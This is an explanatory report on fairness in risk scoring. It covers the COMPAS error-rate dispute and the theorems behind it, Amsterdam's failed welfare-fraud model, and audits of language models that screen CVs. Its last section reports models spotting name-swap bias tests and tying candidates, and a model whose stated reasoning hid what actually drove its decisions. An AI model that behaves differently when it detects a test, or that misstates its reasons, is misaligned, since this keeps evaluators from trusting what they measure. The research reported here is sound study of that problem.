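The reporters obtained Broward County's scores from 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for new arrests. They treated a medium or high score as a flag. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for 7,214 people whom the reporters could follow for two years. The table shows the results for Black and white defendants, with some percentages calculated from those counts.

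| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Flagged | 2,174 (59%) | 854 (35%) |
| Wrongly flagged, among those with no new arrest | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Missed, among those with a new arrest | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| New arrest, among those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

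Angwin and her colleagues based their charge of bias on the two kinds of error. Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Among people who were, it had failed to flag white defendants far more often than Black ones.

The company based its defence on the last row. In both groups, about six in ten flagged defendants were arrested again, so a judge could read a flag the same way whatever the defendant's race. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Academic critics of the investigation also found that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups.

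The counts need some caution because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports a mistake in how the newsroom built its two-year data sets. Some critics also thought a medium score shouldn't count as a flag, but the gap in error rates remained when Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, counted only high scores.

COMPAS also fails the company's own standard when men and women are compared. By ProPublica's estimate, 61% of men with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women. A judge who treated a high score the same way for both would have overestimated the women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

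### The definitions in formulas

Y is 1 if a person has the outcome, here a new arrest within two years, and 0 if not. S is the person's score and R is their group. P(A | B) is the probability of A among the cases where B is true. The definitions require these probabilities to be the same in every group.

| Definition | What must be equal across groups | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | P(Y = 1 \| S = s, R), for every score s | A given score means the same risk |
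| Equal predictive value | P(Y = 1 \| flagged, R) | A flag is right equally often |
| Equal error rates | P(flagged \| Y = 0, R) and P(not flagged \| Y = 1, R) | The tool wrongly flags, and misses, the same shares of people |

The probability in the middle row is the positive predictive value (PPV). The two in the bottom row are the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR).

Calibration doesn't guarantee equal predictive value across groups. Suppose a score of 5 means a 50% risk and a score of 10 means an 80% risk in both groups, and the tool flags people with either score. If 80 of every 100 flagged people in one group have a 10 and the rest have a 5, a flag is right 74% of the time. If the proportions are reversed in the other group, a flag is right only 56% of the time.

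A fourth definition, statistical parity, requires the tool to flag the same share of each group. Chouldechova thinks this is hard to justify for predicting crime but better suited to hiring. Name-based tests of AI hiring tools compare how often applicants succeed when only their names differ.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed that the gap in error rates follows from simple arithmetic. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people have the outcome.

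1. The number of people with the outcome is pN. The tool misses a share FNR of them, so it correctly flags pN(1 − FNR).
2. A share PPV of all flags are correct, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. The number of wrong flags is therefore pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The number of people without the outcome is (1 − p)N. Dividing the wrong flags by this number gives the false positive rate:

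FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 people, and in both groups its PPV is 60% and its FNR is 40%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
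| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who do not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in group B to be flagged.

The tool's designers could aim for equal error rates instead. If the FPR were 30% and the FNR 40% in both groups, 67% of flags would be correct in group A but only 46% in group B. A judge who knew this would have reason to take a flag less seriously for someone from group B.

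The identity also shows how much of the COMPAS gap came from base rates. The factor p/(1 − p) was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for both groups, its false positive rate would still have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, compared with the actual ratio of 1.9. The difference arose because COMPAS flagged a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants, though its slightly higher PPV for Black defendants partly offset this.

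### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

The identity applies to a tool that either flags a person or doesn't. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that state a probability. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of, say, 0.7, 70% have the outcome.
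- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the two groups have equal base rates.

A short argument shows why. Let x be the average score of the people in a group who have the outcome, and y the average score of those who don't. The average for the whole group is px + (1 − p)y. Calibration makes this equal to the base rate p, and rearranging gives

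y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

If both groups have the same x and y but different base rates, the equation can hold for both only when x is 1 and y is 0. Prediction is then perfect, because everyone with the outcome has a score of 1 and everyone else has 0. If the base rates are equal, the conflict disappears, and even a useless score that gives everyone the base rate meets all three conditions.

Similarly, scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the data come close to one of these exceptions. The theorem doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a panel of judges as well as to a computer.

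### What better prediction would change

Greater accuracy reduces the conflict. If the PPV in the worked example rose to 90% and the FNR fell to 10%, the tool would wrongly flag 50 people in group A and 30 in group B, down from 200 and 120. The false positive rates would be 10% and 4.3%. The gap would shrink from 23 percentage points to 6, but the rate in group A would still be 2.3 times the rate in group B. As long as the PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, that ratio depends only on the base rates. Someone would still have to decide whether this distribution of the remaining errors is acceptable.

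Forecasters of fair AI therefore need to say which kind of decision they mean. A housing-benefit claim usually has a right answer that a careful official could find in the documents and the rules. A system that nearly always found it would satisfy nearly every definition of fairness based on errors. Nobody can look up whether a defendant will reoffend, so perfect prediction is much further off.

Progress on predicting reoffending has been slow. Researchers often measure a tool's performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a higher score to a random person who reoffends than to a random person who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. They found only one real-world use of advanced machine learning to predict reoffending, by Pennsylvania's parole board, and simulations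 don't consistently show that it beats older methods. This may be because the tools use a few simple facts, such as age, criminal record and employment, which leave little room for a more complex model to improve predictions.

### Which definition should come first

One reply to the impossibility results is that some definitions matter more than others. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that without calibration, the same score can mean different risks in different groups, which gives the people using it an incentive to treat those groups differently. Someone who puts public safety first may care most about whether a flag is reliable.

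The case for equal error rates is strongest when a flag leads to punishment. Suppose flagged defendants serve 12 months and everyone else serves none. At the COMPAS error rates, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 5.4 months, compared with 2.8 for white defendants. The case may be weaker when a high score leads to extra help, as intended with some probation tools. A false positive then wastes a place on a programme, and a missed case may be the more serious error. The choice of definition therefore depends on what the score is for, and a city that builds its own model has to make that choice, as Amsterdam did for welfare fraud.

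All of these definitions also rely on an incomplete record of who reoffended. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch three-quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded base rates would be 30% and 20%, although the true rates are the same. A score could then be perfectly calibrated to the arrest records and still show a difference between the groups that does not exist.

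### How large the trade-off is in practice

A tool that departs slightly from one definition of fairness can come much closer to meeting another. Based on the Broward counts, if COMPAS had had the same error rates for Black defendants as for white defendants, its PPV would have been about 70% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Accepting that 11-point difference would have removed gaps of about 20 points in both error rates. Chouldechova thinks that allowing the PPV to differ may sometimes be the best option.

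This would probably mean giving Black defendants a higher cutoff than white defendants. A court would then be applying different standards by race, which is hard to defend in public and could be open to legal challenge. Chouldechova calculates that matching the two false positive rates while keeping the PPV equal would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, compared with 28% under the actual score.

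*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that a model can be approximately fair and still predict usefully, but that the trade-off worsens as the groups' base rates move apart. It also proves that no finite list of criteria comparing two groups can certify a model as fair. Testing a model against more definitions can therefore reveal more kinds of unfairness, but passing those tests never rules out all of them.

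### Comparing scores with human decisions

Without a score, judges still have to predict who will reoffend, and they may do it worse. The theorem applies to their predictions too, although people rarely record them or measure their error rates. Suppose judges wrongly detained 50% of the harmless people in group A and 30% in group B, while the tool in the worked example would detain 40% and 17%. The ratio between the groups would be worse with the tool, but rejecting it for that reason would mean detaining more harmless people in both groups.

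It is hard to find out which is better because judges' decisions affect the evidence. A defendant in jail can't commit the crime the judge feared, so nobody learns whether the defendant would have committed it if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a way around this problem for bail decisions in one US city. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendation, and most of those judges did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Some judges' overrides therefore improve decisions, but a court would need to know which judges those are.

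*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports contrary evidence from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial score based on age and criminal history. A judge saw the score in a random selection of bail hearings and decided the others without it. The interim data cover 1,891 cases. The judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30% of cases without the score and about 25% with it. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. Following the PSA automatically would have been worse than relying on the judge, largely because it would have required cash bail from more people who would not have reoffended. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

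These results may differ because the places, algorithms and judges differed, and they don't justify a general claim that either people or algorithms are better. In a simpler comparison in 2018, Dressel and Farid asked untrained online volunteers to predict reoffending. The volunteers did about as well as COMPAS, which was right about 65% of the time, according to *Μπορούν οι αλγόριθμοι να δικάζουν;*, an article on the Greek news site Dnews. But the volunteers read summaries, which is different from working as a judge. Judges can consider things a score leaves out, such as remorse, but tiredness and a defendant's manner can also mislead them.

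A score's effect on fairness also depends on how judges respond to it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the Dane County trial, found tentative signs that the PSA helped women avoid unnecessarily harsh decisions and made the judge stricter with men whom the PSA rated as risky.

### Risk scores since 2016

Courts kept using risk scores despite the dispute. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS at sentencing, with written warnings about its use, although defendants could not examine the formula. Many US states now use algorithms to predict pretrial misconduct, according to McKay's *Who decides?* (2025). Most risk tools still rely on older statistical methods, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

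How a tool presents its result can matter more than that average suggests. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions that judges made with and without an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. A recommendation may make leniency less risky for a judge, who can point to it if the defendant later commits a crime.

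Catalonia's prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi to predict reoffending since 2009. The EU's AI Act classifies such tools as high-risk. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) uses RisCanvi to study a problem that comparisons between groups can miss. Several models can be about equally accurate overall but give the same prisoner different predictions, so the result may depend on which model the developers happened to choose.

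Michigan plans to start a pilot in several men's prisons in December 2026, using software from the non-profit Recidiviz to help assign prisoners to one of five security levels, which affect their living conditions and access to programmes. Dir.bg's *Затворите в САЩ поверяват оценката на затворниците на AI* reports that the prison department expects the tool to predict violence about 30% better, but it is unclear how the department arrived at that figure. The software won't decide on parole. In Louisiana, by contrast, a "moderate risk" score automatically barred a blind 70-year-old wheelchair user with a clean disciplinary record from applying for parole.

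Michigan's 30% figure also doesn't show which prisoners the remaining errors will affect. A tool can predict violence better overall while the gap in false positive rates between two groups grows.

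## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam had to choose among these definitions of fairness when it built Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city spent four years designing the model, testing it for bias and correcting it, then tried it on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the investigative newsroom analysed the model for a joint project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and gave them the totals. Some of the results didn't exactly match the city's earlier figures, but the reporters saw no sign that anyone had altered the data.

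### Why the city wanted a model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may refer it to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit the home unannounced, which may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, the city's welfare policy adviser, in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Pulitzer Center's copy of an MIT Technology Review article.

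Missing an error also harms people, because they have to repay any benefits they weren't entitled to. The city mainly wanted to keep vulnerable people out of debt, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025). The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. One internal document projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

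Officials also wanted to avoid another childcare-benefits scandal. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits, and over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, some into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021.

### What the model learned from

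The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, so the data covered only people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious. More than half of these cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The city admitted that the label was partly a matter of opinion. If caseworkers had judged one group more harshly, the model could learn to rate that group as riskier.

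Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff could see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. This didn't guarantee equal treatment, because the remaining characteristics could still differ between groups. If migrants move house more often, for example, a model that counts addresses will tend to give them different scores.

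Smart Check couldn't reject anyone. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

### The objections of welfare recipients

The city presented its plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and their representatives. The council objected to variables such as year of birth, and the developers removed age and reduced the number of variables. In March 2022 the council still advised the city to stop. It said that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate.

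Deloitte, the consulting firm, approved the project, as did the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission. The city went ahead.

### The definition of fairness

Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures of fairness for the first version of the model, and they don't all favour the same group.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
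| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, among all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the fourth because flags against them were more often wrong. The COMPAS dispute had the same pattern.

The city chose the second measure, the false positive share, and aimed to make it equal across groups. It reasoned that investigations without cause do harm, so every group should bear the same burden of them. It rejected the fourth measure as too focused on the model's efficiency.

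The false positive share equals the false positive rate (the third measure) multiplied by the share of the group that needs no investigation. The figures in the table imply that 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed none. If the model had met the city's definition of fairness by wrongly flagging the same share of each group, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have been about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent Dutch one.

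It does have the practical advantage that a city can calculate it from just the number of applicants in each group and the results of investigating those it flagged. Calculating the false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged applicants had done nothing wrong, and the city doesn't investigate most of them.

### Bias in the first version

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then checked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

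The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which governments rarely do before they bring in an algorithm. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

### How reweighting worked

The developers corrected the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Suppose investigators had found problems in 40 of 100 Western cases and 60 of 100 non-Western cases. If each Western case with problems counts as 1.25 cases and each Western case without them counts as 0.83, the group has the weight of 50 cases with problems and 50 without. Swapping the weights does the same for the non-Western group. The weighted data then shows no overall link between nationality and problems, so the model gains less from relying on characteristics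 that stand in for nationality.

On past applications, this led the model to wrongly flag almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the fourth measure, the share of flags that were wrong, grew substantially. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap also widened. The city had tried to correct only the nationality bias.

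Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned officials that equal results for migrants as a whole wouldn't guarantee equal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. Such biases would also be hard to detect because the groups would be small. Four yes-or-no characteristics divide people into 16 groups, so even 1,600 applications would give an average of only 100 per group, and far fewer that were wrongly flagged.

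### The live pilot

The pilot ran from April to August 2023 according to the city, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation.

Amsterdam built Smart Check to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more. Its flags were about as likely as the caseworkers' to lead to a justified investigation. More than half of earlier investigations had found nothing, so probably about half or more of the people Smart Check flagged had done nothing wrong.

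The bias also returned, in the opposite direction. The table shows which group each method wrongly flagged more often.

| | Caseworkers | First version | Reweighted, on past applications | Reweighted, in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men | Not corrected | Women |

In the pilot the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that it wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, which the city hadn't checked.

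The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the final evaluation found that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The reporters' version deserves more weight because they published their data and code, though those data also came from the city. The comparison with caseworkers is weak in both accounts. Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, leaving no current bias figure for comparison, whereas the Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed the same applications.

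### Why the correction failed on new applicants

The excess of flags has a fairly simple explanation. A model trained on data in which half the cases are problems will overestimate the risk when problems are rare. Its score s can be adjusted for this by converting it into odds and scaling them:

corrected odds = s/(1 − s) × [b/(1 − b)] / [t/(1 − t)]

Here t is the share of problem cases in the training data and b is the share among real applicants. The true value of b is unknown, so suppose it equals the caseworkers' flagging rate of 7%, and that t is 50%. A score of 0.56 then corresponds to a risk of only about 9%. To flag only people with a real risk of at least 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. The formula assumes that the training data and real applicants differ only in how common problem cases are. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was too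 low and that raising it would have been easy.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and a higher threshold wouldn't necessarily have removed it. Reweighting fits a correction to one set of people, and that correction may not suit another. Suppose the first version overestimated the risk of past non-Western applicants by 10 points, and reweighting took those 10 points off. If the uncorrected model would have overestimated the risk of non-Western applicants in 2023 by only 4 points, the corrected one would underestimate it by 6, and Western applicants would receive more of the wrong flags.

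The 2023 applicants may well have differed from the people in the training and earlier test data. The training data left out everyone caseworkers had never suspected, and the earlier test used applications made during the pandemic. But this can't directly explain why the bias against men became a bias against women, since the developers hadn't corrected for sex. Reweighting may have unintentionally changed how the model treated characteristics that differ between men and women.

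Chance may also explain some of the reversal. For example, if the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, the gap would be about 22%. A model that treated both sexes equally would still produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. With three times as many applications, roughly what a full year might have brought, it would do so only about 1% of the time.

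### Why the city stopped

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The city had required that the model not discriminate, and the project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the team could not "definitely" rule that out. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The council agreed with his decision the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

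### Did it need more time?

De Koning wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, and there are some strong arguments for this. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, and a longer pilot would have shown whether the new bias was real. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, also points out that stopping wasn't a neutral choice, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

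Opponents argue that no refinement would have made the task suitable for prediction. De Zwart objects to using data on past behaviour to judge what citizens will do, which he says nobody can predict. In November 2023 he advised the city that the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city hadn't shown the model was useful enough to justify that risk.

The numbers support part of his argument. If caseworkers flag 70 of every 1,000 applicants and just under half of those flags are justified, they find roughly 30 real problems, which fits the council's estimate of 3%, and wrongly flag about 40 people. To do better, a model that found the same 30 would have to wrongly flag fewer than 40 of the other 970, or about 4%. The first version had wrongly flagged at least 26% of people who needed no investigation. A higher threshold would have reduced that figure, but the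 model would have missed more real problems.

On this evidence, the pilot was too short to prove that a fair model was impossible. But the city had little reason to expect a large benefit from another year, and the model's errors would have harmed applicants in the meantime.

### What Amsterdam and others have done since

In March 2025 Bodaar said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again: "Niente, zero, nada." According to the Pulitzer Center article, the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its caseworkers. The city's *Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the council, describes the existing safeguards: a second employee checks every decision, and staff can take a course on working without prejudice. A second check may not help much if both employees share the same assumptions.

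Amsterdam has kept other welfare algorithms. In October 2023, some weeks before the city cancelled Smart Check, its executive wrote that giving up algorithms altogether was neither possible nor desirable. City of Amsterdam (2023) gives traffic wardens' scan cars as one useful example. One welfare system compares self-employed people's benefit applications with official records and grants about 5% of them without an employee, according to the Algorithm Register. It checks facts against rules and can only speed up approvals. De Zwart had asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Algorithm Register's *DIAfragma* describes a system with a related aim, which the city has used since 2022 to help eligible households take up low-income schemes.

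Other governments have mostly changed course under pressure from courts or reporters. A Dutch court ruled in 2020 that SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, was unlawful. Rotterdam suspended its model, which AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell called essentially "random guessing" in Lighthouse Reports (2023). In France, campaigners are challenging the national welfare agency's algorithm in court.

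An advisory commission concluded in Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023) that cities may use algorithms to choose which welfare recipients to re-examine, but only under strict conditions. Outsiders can rarely check whether a system meets such conditions. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audits five years of decisions by a working public employment system, notes that independent evaluations of such systems are still scarce.

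## Language models that screen job applicants

Many employers already screen job applicants with AI. According to a UK survey cited in *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), 62% of companies use AI in hiring. Much of this software is older than language models. Researchers rarely get to test a real employer's system, so most of the evidence on language models comes from experiments with invented or altered applications.

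### How a model scores an application

Suppose a firm advertises for an accounts assistant and 300 people apply. The screening software puts one CV at a time into a language model's context window, along with the job requirements and an instruction to score the candidate from 1 to 10. The software then sorts the 300 scores and shows a recruiter the top 20, so a person may never see the other 280 applications.

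Instead of a score, the firm could ask for a yes or no, a grade such as strong or weak, a mark for each requirement, a choice between two candidates, or a ranking of several. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, compared these six methods on four language models. They built 210 CVs for 14 jobs, with known differences in qualifications, and asked 15 specialists to check that the differences made sense. Scores generally reflected the differences better than yes-or-no answers did. When a model chose between two candidates, its choice depended significantly on which one came first.

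### Tests that change only the name

The usual test for bias predates AI. Researchers send employers matched applications that differ in the name and count who gets a call back. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than distinctively Black ones in Boston and Chicago. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of white names, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

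Researchers can give a language model the same CV under different names. A consistent difference in the results must then come from the name or something it suggests, such as social class.

Early tests of this kind gave conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of 750,000 prompts that found hiring and salary recommendations favoured white female-sounding names. A large experiment in 2025 found higher scores for women and lower scores for Black men with comparable qualifications. In 2023, Alex Tamkin and colleagues found that a model favoured women and minorities, and that simply telling it to ignore race and gender removed most of the effect.

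### What happened when the prompt became realistic

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether instructions to avoid bias still work in conditions closer to real hiring. They took 111 real CVs from information technology, varied the race and gender that each one signalled, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, and they averaged the results across the four. When the prompt contained little else, the racial gap in interview rates was close to zero in the commercial models and below 2 percentage points in the open ones.

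They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same CV. The gap in Mistral Small, an open model, grew from 2 points to 11. Gender gaps favoured women and were generally smaller. The gaps remained when the researchers deleted the phrases in Meta's description about valuing people from all backgrounds.

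Asking the commercial models to reason step by step before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer that had tested only the first prompt would have wrongly concluded that step-by-step reasoning fixed the problem.

The models' written reasons didn't reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the candidate's race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Deleting names doesn't reliably remove the bias, because models also favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni network of Howard University or Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions, over otherwise identical candidates from Georgetown or Emory.

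### Removing the signal inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also reduced the bias by changing the model's internal calculations. As a model reads, it turns each token into a long list of numbers called activations. The method works in four steps:

1. Run texts about two groups, such as Black and white people, through the model and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other to get the direction in which the groups differ. Rescale it to a length of 1 and call it u.
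3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, and call it b.
4. When the model reads a CV, move every activation v to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the first averaged 4 for one group and 2 for the other. Then u is (1, 0) and b is 3. Two CVs that differ only in the name might produce (4, 7) and (2, 7). After the edit, both become (3, 7), so the later calculations give the same result for both. The edit doesn't change the second number, which might reflect experience.

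On four open models, this edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The researchers found the directions using invented scenarios, yet the edit also worked on real CVs and on the college affiliations. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An employer that rents a closed model can't make this edit itself, because it has no access to the activations. The experiments left out detailed job descriptions, so they were simpler than real screening.

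### Audits published in 2026

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026 on 6,006 real job postings. They created 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name, and asked each model whether to advance each candidate to a phone interview. The table shows six of the models. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, is the share of pairs in which the model advanced one candidate but not the other.

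| Model | Released | Candidates advanced | Racial gap | Pairs split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 2.1 points, favouring white names | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 48% | 0.6 points, favouring Black names | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | 3.0 points, favouring Black names | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | Not significant | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 78% | Not significant | 7.4% |
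| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 1.6 points, favouring Black names | 5.9% |

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations, but only one of their models dates from 2023, so the earlier result could be specific to GPT-3.5.

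Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, ran a stricter test on five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They fixed their main test before collecting data and covered hiring, lending and medical triage. Each model rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for their number. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Black names received ratings about 0.05 points higher, roughly half the advantage an earlier study had reported for charity applications.

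Roy and colleagues also found little or no name bias in their four models, including for Indian surnames associated with particular castes. These results are encouraging for recent models, but Vohra and Ravikiran tested hiring with only 12 invented CVs and a very short prompt, and Karvonen and Marks's models had also looked fair in that kind of setting.

### Why studies find bias in opposite directions

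One reason is that developers change how models behave after the initial training on large amounts of text. This later stage, post-training, teaches a model to follow instructions and give acceptable answers. Bone and colleagues compared ten open models before and after post-training. The penalty for Black applicants shrank from 7.1 points to 0.2 in Google's Gemma 3, and IBM's Granite 4 went from a 6.5-point penalty to a 1-point advantage. The average change in the other eight was close to zero. Post-training can reverse a bias, as Gao and colleagues suspected, but not in every model.

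The bias a study measures also depends on how it presents candidates to the model. A 2024 study found that models favoured some groups when comparing candidates for a job but gave the same groups lower salaries when considering candidates one at a time. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the candidate listed first in a group of four gained 0.11 places on average, an effect at least as large as any they measured for race or gender. A researcher who always listed white candidates first could mistake this order effect for racial bias.

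Mistakes in a study's design can also make a model look biased when it isn't. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, one version seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points. They then found that the Black and white names had appeared on CVs of different quality. When they compared the same CVs, the difference was 0.01 points.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models the purpose of a request containing four CVs that were identical except for the names, the models identified a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They gave every candidate in these groups the same rank. They also tied candidates whose CVs differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may not have been an attempt to pass a bias test. When the researchers hid the comparison among CVs of varying quality, the models recognised it only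 2% of the time, and there was still no significant racial gap.

### Are the models fairer than human recruiters?

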